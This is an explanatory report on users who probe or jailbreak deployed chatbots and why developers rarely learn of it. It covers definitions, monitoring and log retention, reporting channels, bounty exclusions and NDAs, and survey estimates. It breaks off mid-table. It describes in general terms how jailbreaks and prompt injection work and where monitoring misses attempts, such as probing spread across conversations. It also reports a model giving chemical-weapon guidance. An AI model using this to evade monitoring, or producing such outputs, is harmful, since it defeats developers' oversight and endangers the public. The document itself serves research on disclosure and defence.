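# Unreported probing of deployed AI systems: why developers rarely hear of it and how to estimate it

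## What counts as probing, and how an attempt goes unseen

Companies that run AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude restrict what the chatbots will do, and some users try to get around the restrictions. In an ordinary case, someone writing a novel asks for a violent scene and the chatbot refuses. The writer rewords the request a few times until the chatbot produces the scene, then copies it and closes the window without telling anyone.

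Probing is a user's deliberate attempt to make an AI product do what its restrictions forbid, whatever the motive and whether or not the attempt works. Most people who do it probably have no word for it. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) allowed for this by asking British adults whether a chatbot had ever refused them a task, and then whether they had tried to get the refused answer anyway. One person who had tried mentioned a book and a gory scene. Another was sure that the chatbot had misread the request and that there was nothing wrong with pressing on. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most such cases better than "jailbreaking" does.

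### Attempts, flaws and reports

A jailbreak is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) instead defines a jailbreak in its glossary as an attack by the system's main user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", which includes failed attempts. Under the first definition, a failed attempt is probing but not a jailbreak, so published counts that use different definitions may not be comparable.

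Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions in place of those of its operator or user. It counts as probing when the attacker is the user, typing instructions that contradict the operator's. In indirect prompt injection, the text comes from someone else. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, which a recruiter's software then feeds to a model. The applicant never uses the AI product, and any log would show the attempt under the recruiter's account. A monitoring system that looks for injected text may flag this, but the user isn't probing, so anyone counting the flags has to exclude such cases. Probing includes both jailbreaking, a term that *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*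 (2026) reserves for requests that are out of bounds in every context, and direct prompt injection, its term for requests that clash with the operator's own instructions.

An attempt is something a person does at a particular time. A flaw is a lasting condition or behaviour of the system that allows someone to violate a safety, security or other policy, and thousands of attempts can exploit the same flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as its broadest category, whether or not anyone intended harm or harm has followed. It defines an incident as a real-world event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Taken literally, that definition includes the novelist's gory scene if it broke the product's rules, which is probably more than most people would want the word to cover.

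A report is a message about an attempt or a flaw that someone deliberately sends to the developer, or to a body that passes it on. A screenshot on social media is not a report, even if the developer's staff see it. Longpre and colleagues say that many jailbreaks end up on social media.

People probe for different reasons. Some are curious, some, like the novelist, only want the answer, and others do it as a hobby. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who test language models, found curiosity, fun and concern among the motives. One participant talked about a tweet that 100,000 people saw, and another had friends and family play at getting forbidden answers out of a model. Researchers probe to find risks. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) adds people who want material for fraud, hate speech or misinformation. A log records what somebody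 typed, and the same sentence can come from any of these people. They are unlikely to be equally willing to report, so a single reporting rate for "users" averages over groups that may have little in common.

### Detected or not, reported or not

The developer's monitoring may flag an attempt, and somebody may report it. Either can happen without the other.

| | Somebody reports it | Nobody reports it |
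|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring flags it** | *a*: the developer has both a flag and a person's account of what happened | *b*: the developer has a flag and no message |
| **Monitoring misses it** | *c*: the developer learns of it only from the report | *d*: the developer has neither |

If the letters stand for numbers of attempts, the total is *N* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. The reporting rate is (*a* + *c*) / *N*, and the share that monitoring catches is (*a* + *b*) / *N*. A developer can in principle count *a*, *b* and *c*, after removing from *b* the conversations that monitoring flagged by mistake, since those are not attempts. To separate *a* from *c*, someone has to match each report to a line in the log, and an anonymous message that describes a method without a date or an account may match nothing. Nobody can count *d* directly, and because *N* includes *d*, the developer can't calculate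 either rate without estimating it.

The developer has the attempts in *b* on file even though nobody reported them. If automated systems flag a chat as a breach of Anthropic's usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The novelist's chat could therefore stay on file for years even if the novelist never contacted anyone about it.

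Some attempts in *d* can still be found, because a hosted service may hold the text of a conversation that its monitoring passed over. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of traffic through its API (the interface by which other companies' software calls its models) for up to 30 days, and those logs may include prompts and responses. Until the log is deleted, a better detector or a suspicious investigator can find the attempt and move it from *d* to *b*. But a developer that holds a log may not know what is in it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a policy for its most capable models under which no employee can read retained conversations by default, and human review happens only through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. An unreported attempt is therefore not always unknown to the developer, and some attempts fall in between,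 recorded but not reviewed by anyone.

### Where no log exists

Some attempts leave the developer no record, most clearly when the model runs on the user's own machine. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people can run it without sending the developer any requests. NIST notes that they can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and that some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones. David C advises operators to watch for failed calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failures may reveal it early. But if the attacker refines it on a private machine, the hosted service receives only the finished attack.

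Business customers approved for no-retention terms can keep their content out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, but they are then responsible for making sure that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated checks still assess each interaction as it happens. These checks cannot compare one interaction with another, so they can miss probing spread across conversations that each look harmless alone. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one.

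Anthropic and OpenAI answered this problem differently in 2026. From June, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its strongest models, even for customers who were used to none, and said it expected the decision to be unpopular. In August, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage to which only the customer has the keys. OpenAI receives an alert's category and severity but none of the text. An attempt can therefore count as detected even though nobody at OpenAI can read it or check whether the flag was right unless the customer shares the content. The difference has since narrowed. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary no-retention option for eligible customers until the company can offer a scheme in which monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud. These no-retention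 options aren't open to people on ordinary consumer plans. Axios reports that OpenAI's controls don't apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro users.

Longpre and colleagues point out that people reach Claude through Anthropic's website, through the API and inside other firms' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. The firm behind such a product knows who the user is, while the model's developer may see only requests from one business customer. Cloud resale adds another intermediary. On Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies rent models from several developers, AWS requires customers to turn on data sharing with the model's provider before they can call Claude Fable 5. This requirement suggests that developers can't assume they will receive such data.

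### How an attempt becomes a report

For a report to do any good, four things have to happen in a row. The user has to see something worth reporting, know of a channel, decide to use it, and have the message reach a team that can act on it. The probability of the whole is a product:

P(report reaches the right team) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

Each factor is the share of people who pass that step among those who passed the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four values are 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.8. Of 10,000 people who probed, 4,000 see something worth reporting. Of those, 1,200 know where to send it, 300 write, and 240 of the messages arrive where they should. That is 2.4%, from a chain in which no single step loses more than three-quarters of the people who get to it. (The reporting rate proper is 3%, since a message counts as a report once somebody has sent it.)

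The product can also be used to compare possible improvements. In the invented case, flawless delivery would bring in 60 more useful reports. Doubling the share of people who know of a channel would bring in 240 more if the newcomers were as willing to write as those who already knew, which is doubtful.

In this formula, *p*₂ is the share of people who know a reporting channel among those who saw something worth reporting, so a survey finding that 10% of all users know one does not give *p*₂. Researchers are more likely than the novelist both to recognise a serious flaw and to know where to report it. When the same people tend to pass several steps, multiplying averages for the whole population gives a result that is too low.

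There is some evidence on two of the steps, although it comes from specialists. Longpre and colleagues found that many of the AI flaw researchers they spoke with did not know of existing reporting channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Ordinary users presumably know less. Delivery can also fail, because developers often have two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report, and a well-meant message can easily go to the wrong one. Google's vulnerability programme, for example, accepts three of the company's four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about content elsewhere. People who do know a channel may still keep quiet, as much out of fear or indifference as because of the forms.

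### What to count

One can count probing by person, account, conversation, attempt or distinct method, and the choice can change the result by orders of magnitude. Anthropic mentions a technique of sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If a hypothetical user made 300 such attempts over ten conversations and two accounts, then sent the developer a single report citing one successful attempt, the reporting rate would be 100% counted by person but 1 in 300 counted by attempt.

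| Unit | Number | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 100% |
| Accounts | 2 | 50% |
| Conversations | 10 | 10% |
| Single attempts | 300 | 0.3% |
| Distinct methods | 1 | 100% |

All five figures are correct. The rates can also differ in the opposite direction. If the user posts the method online and 5,000 others copy it without reporting it, the rate per method is still 100%, but the rate per person drops to about 0.02%.

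The period matters as much as the unit. Grosse and Ebert asked whether people had *ever* tried to get past a refusal, so somebody who did it once, long before the survey, counts the same as somebody who does it nightly. That share can't be compared with a count from one month's logs, which would miss the first person and might record the second thirty times. A figure such as "5% of probing is reported" has no meaning without a unit and a period.

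In most of these units, a better target than a 100% reporting rate is for somebody to report each distinct serious flaw soon after finding it, especially where the developer has no log to fall back on. If 5,000 people use one method, the developer needs only one report, provided it gives the model, the version and the route of access, which developers told Longpre and colleagues they need in order to fix anything. The other 4,999 reports would mostly take up the time of the people who sort them. Many attempts reveal no flaw, and a fraudster with a working method will not report it under any scheme. Each affected developer needs its own report, because recipients do not by default pass reports on to each other.

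## Why people who find a way round the restrictions do not report it

A novelist who talks a chatbot into writing a gory scene probably never thinks of reporting it, so reporting forms and legal terms don't affect the decision. A researcher who has a universal jailbreak may come much closer to reporting it and still send nothing. Most of the evidence on why people don't report concerns people like the researcher, and little concerns ordinary users. It comes from consultations with experts, interviews with enthusiasts, companies' published policies and the accounts of people who tried to report. It is reasonable to infer that ordinary users see nothing to report and don't know where they would send a report, but these are not research findings. Any claim about whether fear of a ban deters some of them is close to guesswork.

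### No reason to report

Someone who only wanted an answer has no reason to think they have discovered anything by getting it. One person in Grosse and Ebert's survey blamed the chatbot for misreading the request. If that person had written to the company at all, they would probably have complained about the refusal.

People who probe for pleasure know that they have got past a restriction, but they may not think it concerns the developer. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* draws on interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. The researchers first approached those most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each of them for more names. These people were more likely than most to recognise a flaw, yet one of them said of getting a private chatbot to say something rude that if "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?" He saw a problem only when an attack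 reached other people, as when pranksters got social media bots to insult strangers. By that test, the novelist has nothing to report, and much other probing isn't worth reporting either.

A hobbyist who comes to think a finding matters may no longer be able to demonstrate it. Most of the interviewees kept no organised record of their prompts or the model's outputs, and one described his notes as "a jumbled mess". Developers also keep updating their models, so an input that works today may fail tomorrow, but recipients of a report want to see the flaw for themselves. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the public reporting policies of 264 AI vendors and found that five cited a lack of reproducibility as a reason for excluding some AI flaws.

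None of the interview study's three research questions concerned reporting, so the idea that messy notes keep people from reporting is an inference. The interviews also took place in ChatGPT's first two months, when there were few places to report a jailbreak.

### No known channel

In their 2026 paper, Longpre and colleagues looked most closely at whether people can find somewhere to report. They compared 12 prominent reporting systems run by AI developers, incident databases and security bodies. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they recorded what each form asked for, which problems it covered and whether the recipient shared reports with anyone else. In the summer of 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine employees of AI developers.

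The finding that many AI researchers did not know of the reporting channels comes from these conversations. Some were also unsure which channel to use for a particular flaw, and AI researchers knew less than software security experts about the bodies that coordinate security reports between companies. The paper gives no percentages, so it does not provide a value for *p*₂, the share who know of a channel, even for researchers. The team did not consult ordinary users as a group.

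The forms vary a great deal. The table lists eight of the 12. CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency, and ATLAS is a MITRE Corporation project that collects attacks on AI systems.

| Reporting system | Required fields | All fields | Takes anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, vulnerability form | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
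| OpenAI, content report | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |

Across all 12 systems the forms run from 7 to 53 fields, and only the three marked "yes" allow anonymity. (One of the 12, from the OECD, is a framework that some governments use internally, and the public can't yet submit anything through it.)

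The length of reporting forms probably gets more blame than it deserves. The 53-field form is MITRE's. Developers' own forms have 20 fields at most, and most of Anthropic's are optional. The work adds up when a flaw affects several companies, because each has its own form and its own idea of what counts. Researchers asked Longpre and colleagues more than once where to send such a flaw, and the answer was often several places. The security researchers in the consultation worried that long forms put people off, but the paper has no figures on how many people abandon a form partway.

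Smaller companies often have no reporting channel. Piao and colleagues took their 264 vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for a channel in standard security files, on bounty platforms, through search engines and on each company's website. They found none for 96 of the vendors (36%), not even a security email address. They concede that they may have missed a few, but a user searching for ten minutes would be unlikely to do better. Among companies that supply the models themselves, only 8% had no channel. The maker of a chatbot used by millions of people therefore very likely has one, whether or not its users know about it. Users of a small product built on another company's model may not even know which company made the model.

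Ordinary users can report a problem through the feedback button under an answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) tried Google's for *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and has nowhere to explain the method. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Their article argues for reform, but anyone with an account can check its description of the button. A thumbs-down can count as a report if the user means it as one, but someone who has just spent ten minutes getting an answer seems unlikely to mark it as a bad one.

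### Findings that the channel excludes

A person who looks up how to report a finding may learn that the company doesn't want it. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, which rewards outsiders for reporting ways to abuse its products. The programme covers ways to evade an account ban, and third-party text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are getting a model to use rude language or to give information that anyone could find with a search engine.

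The exclusion has exceptions. OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and invites researchers to apply. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and a definite step would fix them. A specialist could infer that a serious jailbreak might qualify, but someone who skims the page will probably conclude that it doesn't.

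OpenAI is not unusual here. Only 48 of the vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample mentioned AI flaws in their policies at all, as of August 2025, and these figures count how often the policies accepted or excluded each kind:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
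| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

A company can welcome reports of AI flaws in general and still not want reports of jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues count Google and Meta among the nine most supportive vendors in their sample, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that both exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, as does SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Barton-Cooper and Gleave found concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks only at OpenAI and Anthropic. These are mostly programmes that researchers must apply to join, although Anthropic recently opened one to everyone for cyber jailbreaks of a single model.

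The vendors do have reasons. Google's, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, are that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may not be feasible. The first is a good argument for ignoring a gory scene, but a much weaker one if the session yields help with a weapon, which puts people outside the session at risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer the second by saying that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides could be right, because a fix for one class leaves others open, but developers would then still benefit from hearing about each new class.

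Some vendors exclude AI problems from their bounty programmes but still accept unpaid reports of them through another form or address. Piao and colleagues list eight such vendors, including OpenAI. It is not known how many people stop reading at "out of scope" and never look for the other form. This obstacle probably matters very little for ordinary users, because few of them would ever open a bounty programme's rules.

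### Admitting a breach of the rules

Reporting a jailbreak means telling the company that you broke its terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies and that the usual legal protections for security researchers may not cover it.

Those protections take the form of a safe harbour, a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its system in good faith within stated rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of those that don't. Overall, about a third of the policies they collected had one. But if the rules put jailbreaks out of scope, a person who reports one can't be sure the promise applies.

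Anonymity would help, but of the four developer forms in the survey of reporting systems, only Anthropic's allows it. Even there, the details that make a report useful (the model, the time and the exact prompt) may also let staff find the reporter's account in the log.

Even an unlikely punishment can deter someone from reporting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user values an account and its saved history at £400 and thinks reporting carries a 3% chance of losing it. Reporting then has an expected cost of £12 and takes half an hour of writing, for no payment and possibly no reply. The user may lose nothing by staying silent. *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023) notes that Dutch law forbids people to abuse a software vulnerability but doesn't oblige them to report one.

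Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue from what the policies allow, not from cases of developers punishing someone for a report, so their argument doesn't show how often the fear keeps people quiet. The fear is older than chatbots. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) cites "Cyber Researchers Fear Legal Repercussions", a 2016 article in The Hill about a US Commerce Department survey. Those researchers tested ordinary software, often with a professional reputation at stake, whereas a chatbot user may not know that the terms of use forbid probing and so may have no such fear.

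The legal danger is plain when a model produces sexual images of children, because possessing the evidence or sending it to the developer may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems tell people what to do in that case, so it is understandable if a finder deletes everything and says nothing.

### Confidentiality agreements

Researchers with the most dangerous jailbreaks face a different obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher has to be accepted and then sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's covers prompts, outputs, findings and all communications.

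Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is sensible, because if a researcher publishes a working method before the developer has fixed the flaw, other people will use it. They object to secrecy without an end date. In conventional software security, a researcher typically kept quiet for a few months while the company repaired the flaw, and then published.

Publication matters to researchers because their careers depend on it. *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022) cites a 2019 survey by HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. About 40% of respondents said they took part to learn and to build a career in security, while only 14% named money and 13% fun. The sample was not representative, but an agreement that pays researchers and forbids them to publish does not give most of them what they mainly want. Even without such an agreement, a firm can often refuse to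 make a report public, and may be more likely to do so when the flaw is embarrassing.

An agreement signed in order to report a jailbreak to one developer may also prevent the finder from reporting it to others. A universal jailbreak found on one developer's model may work on a competitor's, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether someone who has signed may warn the competitor.

They cite mostly critical comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, about OpenAI's biological bounty for GPT-5.5 as evidence that people are already staying away. One commenter was very interested in the subject but thought that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". The comments show that some people object to non-disclosure agreements, but not how many capable people declined to apply, and people who were content to sign had less reason to post. Ordinary users never see these agreements,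 so the effect on the total number of reports must be small, though the effect on the number of serious ones could be much larger.

### Reports that nobody answers

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI. By his own account, he followed the instructions in its bounty programme, which directs reports of problems with model behaviour to a separate safety address. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful responses, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

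This is a single case, told only from the reporter's side. Staff may have read his message and fixed the problem without telling him, but he can't distinguish a silent fix from no fix, and neither gives him much reason to write again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, since a record of a known danger could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Staff may also have had too many messages to answer, and nothing in the case favours one explanation over the other.

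Other accounts suggest he wasn't just unlucky. Gleave, who has personal contacts at several developers, says they are willing to listen but tend to dispute how serious a finding is, and may not act on it. Piao and colleagues recall that Boucher and colleagues had earlier reported a weakness shared by several commercial language systems and got little response. Most of the providers did not fix it at the time.

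Users of OpenAI's discussion forum also complain that reports go unanswered. In a thread titled *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, one writes that even a thorough report will probably get no answer, and proposes a few standard replies such as "duplicate" or "resolved". Another says that just knowing whether the feedback had helped would be an incentive to keep sending it. A third is more forgiving and thinks that many of these problems are research questions without a quick fix. Three people on a forum are weak evidence, but they are customers who tried to report problems.

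Some companies promise to reply to people who report problems. In Piao and colleagues' sample, 65% of the policies that mention AI set out what response a reporter could expect, compared with 31% of the others. Policy documents can't show whether the companies keep these promises.

Getting no reply mostly discourages people from reporting a second time. Unlike the other obstacles, it can't explain why someone never reported at all, unless they had heard about other people's experience. Losing the second report could still be serious, because a person who has found one universal jailbreak is more likely than most to find another.

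### Where the findings go instead

Many people who find a way round the restrictions tell others about it, but not the developer. The interviewees in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* shared their work on Twitter and Reddit, in Discord and Slack groups, and in one case on an invitation-only Slack for professional testers. A post brings replies within minutes, along with credit and new ideas. One interviewee with a background in improvised theatre said that publishing an exchange and answering the people who responded were part of the game. Only one interviewee could recall being criticised for posting jailbreaks, and only once.

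Some people who found a way round the restrictions had aims that a private report would not have served. One wanted the public to stop believing that OpenAI's chief executive had AI under control. Another was looking for work as a tester, and potential employers could see a public post but not a private report.

Developers still learn of some findings that people post in public. In those early months, their own staff came to use the best-known collections of jailbreaks. But a developer that relies on social media learns only what people choose to show off. A screenshot usually doesn't show which version of the system the person used or how they accessed it, and other users see the method as soon as the company does.

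Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, give a closer view of what ordinary users post. They worked with 609 screenshots of conversations with Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot with the character of a female student, which became popular in early 2021. Users had uploaded the screenshots to a fan forum on DC Inside, a site similar to Reddit. For an earlier study, three Korean speakers had labelled each one with what the user seemed to be after:

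| Apparent purpose | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Casual talk, no test | 300 |
| Technical test | 109 |
| Reaction to social issues | 70 |
| Sexual "taming" of the chatbot | 59 |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 |
| Getting private information | 20 |

About half of the posts (309) involved some kind of test. In one example, the user asks Luda which university she attends, what she studies and how tall she is, then posts the conversation under a title announcing that her university and major have been revealed. The user treats the answers as gossip, and nothing in the exchange suggests that they think they have found a flaw or wonder whom to tell about it.

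The labels need some caution. The three speakers agreed only moderately about purpose (a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and not every test in the table is an attempt to get round a restriction. The sample also consists entirely of people who posted, so it can't be used to estimate what share of probing ends up on a forum, and the labels don't record whether anyone also wrote to the company. But the sample does include several hundred examples of ordinary people who recorded their own tests and uploaded them, so for these users, at least, effort was not the obstacle to reporting.

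People may also sell their findings. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Not every sale would be illegal, since Dutch law neither requires people to report a software vulnerability nor forbids them to sell the information to a third party. None of these sources estimates how many jailbreaks are sold. A buyer pays for a method that still works, so both parties have good reason to keep it from the developer, and the attempts that follow will stay in group *d* unless monitoring detects them.

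## Asking users how many have tried

The person who made an attempt knows about it even when monitoring misses it and nobody reports it. A survey can therefore pick up attempts that leave no log, such as those on a model running on someone's own laptop, and researchers can ask people why they didn't tell the developer. But the results depend on people's memory and honesty, and above all on how the researchers word the question.

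### A British survey from 2024

The most direct figure for ordinary users comes from Grosse and Ebert, who surveyed people in June and July 2024 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They gave a one-minute screening questionnaire to 3,270 UK adults who matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity, apart from a small shortfall of Asian people over 55. Of these, 1,166 (35.7%) used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot at least once a week, and 1,043 of the weekly users completed the main survey. The researchers removed 137 people who had failed an attention check, answered too fast or said that they didn't use chatbots after all, which left 906.

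They began by asking whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. Those who said yes went on to how they had noticed, whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot output what it had refused, and why. (Volunteers had found a draft of these questions unclear, so the researchers reworded them before the fieldwork.)

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Never met a refusal | 483 |
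| Met one refusal | 186 |
| Met several refusals | 165 |
| **Total with an answer** | **834** |
| Met a refusal, didn't try to get round it | 107 |
| Met a refusal, tried once | 114 |
| Met a refusal, tried several times | 117 |

So 231 people had tried, which is 27.7% of the 834 with a recorded answer and 25.5% of all 906. This is why the paper gives the share as 28% in one place and a fourth in another. It also says "nearly a third", which is higher than either figure supports. The published counts don't account for the other 72 people, or for 13 who had met a refusal but appear in none of the last three rows. The share of all 906 would be 25.5% if none of those 85 had tried and 34.9% if all of them had. Sampling error adds about three points either way. The data don't support an estimate much more precise than "a quarter, perhaps a little more".

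These are shares of weekly users. Multiplying them by the 35.7% of UK adults who used a chatbot weekly gives 9% to 10% of all UK adults in mid-2024. This excludes anyone who probed a chatbot but used chatbots less than weekly.

The figure also depends on how often chatbots refuse. About 42% of those who answered remembered a refusal, and about two-thirds of those people had tried to get round it. If newer models refuse fewer ordinary requests, the share who have tried could fall without any change in people's willingness to try. Having more time to use chatbots has the opposite effect. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so for most respondents "ever" covered at most 20 months. The same question in late 2026 would cover nearly four years, and more people would have an attempt to report.

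### Why they tried, and who they were

People could give more than one reason. Exploring the chatbot's abilities and boundaries had 129 mentions, entertainment 121 and getting specific information 120, so no motive stands out.

Grosse and Ebert write that 191 people gave a single motive, 65 gave two and 38 gave all three. That makes 294 people, but only 231 had tried. The counts nearly add up if the 191 includes the 65 who gave two motives, leaving 126 who gave one. On that reading, nearly half of those who tried had mixed motives. Anyone who wants to assign separate reporting rates to players, explorers and information seekers would have to decide how to count people who belong to more than one group.

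Gender made the clearest difference. In the sample, 168 of the 520 men (32%) had tried, compared with 60 of the 380 women (16%). The men's rate was twice the women's, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, although the paper describes it as "slightly more men". People who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried, as were the newest and the longest-standing users. Age made no significant difference, and motives did not differ significantly by age or gender.

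When Grosse and Ebert put several of these characteristics into one regression model, none of them predicted who would try. They suggest that overlap between the characteristics may have affected the analysis, since people who rate themselves as good with technology tend to say the same about chatbots. So the survey doesn't explain why some people probe and others don't. The raw difference between men and women is still a good reason not to apply 28% to a particular product without knowing who uses it.

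### Errors in both directions

Grosse and Ebert asked about probing only if respondents remembered a refusal, so some people who had probed were never asked. Someone who expects a refusal and words the first request to avoid one may never be refused. This is probably true of many experienced jailbreakers, who start by pasting in a working method copied from a forum.

Others don't recognise a refusal when they get one. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) collected news stories and Reddit posts about chatbots that had turned away people seeking mental health support, and found that users often described a refusal as a fault, for instance by saying that the chatbot had "stopped working". The collection had only 18 relevant items, all on one subject, so it doesn't show how common this confusion is. But a person who thinks the software crashed will answer "no" to a question about intentional refusals,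 even if they reworded the request until it went through.

Other features of the survey push the figure up. It counted any attempt to get a refused answer, even when the request broke no rule and the chatbot had misunderstood it. Some of the reported refusals may also have been cases where the chatbot was unable to do something, such as open a file, and trying again after that is not probing. Asked how they had noticed the refusal, 47 people said that the chatbot had shown an error, and 25 wrote that it had told them it couldn't do the task or give the answer.

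It is hard to say whether 27.7% is too high or too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the 231 had only corrected a misunderstanding. Removing them would lower the share to about 22%. If a tenth of the 483 people who remembered no refusal had also probed, adding them would bring it back to about 28%. Both assumptions are plausible, and the survey has no data to test either.

The data on how many times each person tried are even less reliable. The questionnaire offered "once" and "frequently" but nothing in between, so someone who had tried three times had no good option. The paper then reports "frequently" as "several times".

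For estimating unreported probing, the larger problem is that the questionnaire has no question on whether the attempt worked, when it happened or whether the person told anybody. The survey gives a rough count of people who have made attempts, but not how many of them reported one. A reader who cites it as evidence that a quarter of users probe and don't report it is assuming the second part, however likely that may be.

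### Later surveys measure other things

No repeat of this survey with the users of 2025 or 2026 seems to have been published, although many more people now use chatbots. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 92.7% of respondents had used a language model, and 73.4% of those did so at least weekly, or about 68% of the whole sample. That is nearly twice the 35.7% of 2024, though the samples may not be comparable. The old 27.7% may not hold for today's users, because people who took up chatbots later may be less inclined to experiment, and today's models refuse different things. Multiplying it by 68% to estimate that 19% of British adults have probed would therefore be unreliable.

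Surveys of teenagers have asked about behavior related to probing but have not measured probing itself. For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,010 American, 928 Brazilian and 1,076 French chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025. The questionnaire, which the Digital Wellness Lab (2026) at Boston Children's Hospital published in full, has three relevant items: how often a chatbot refuses to respond; how likely the teenager is to rephrase, try a different chatbot or give up if a chatbot "can't or won't" help; and how often they "play and mess around", with joking and testing a chatbot's limits as the examples.

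None of these items measures the share of users who have probed. "Can't or won't" combines inability with refusal, and the rephrasing item covers what someone would probably do, not what they did. A teenager who only tells the chatbot jokes would tick the same box as one who spends evenings testing its limits. No item covers whether users told the developer.

Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes a survey of 3,466 American teenagers, again aged 13 to 17. It covers what chatbots had done to them, such as asking for personal information or encouraging something illegal. These experiences don't measure what the teenagers had tried to make chatbots do.

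Surveys of employees report high rates of hidden AI use, but these rates don't measure probing. ASIS's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* covers a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, in which 43% said they shared sensitive workplace information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. These people broke their employer's rules, but the chatbot may have done nothing its developer forbids. An employee can also probe a tool the employer has approved. Both figures do suggest that many people will admit to rule-breaking in a survey.

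A better model for the questions comes from research on age checks for websites and apps. For *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17. Of these, 39% said they had got round a check and a further 14% said they had tried and failed. Asking only about success would have missed about a quarter of those who tried.

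The researchers tested the questionnaire on ten children and their parents before using it. They also referred to "settings or tools" that change a child's apparent location rather than naming the software, to avoid teaching children a method they hadn't thought of. Both precautions would also apply to a survey about chatbots.

### Questions that would measure the gap

A survey of probing should describe the behaviour in everyday words and ask everyone the main question, whether or not they remember a refusal. The wording below is an untested draft.

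| Question | Answers offered | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
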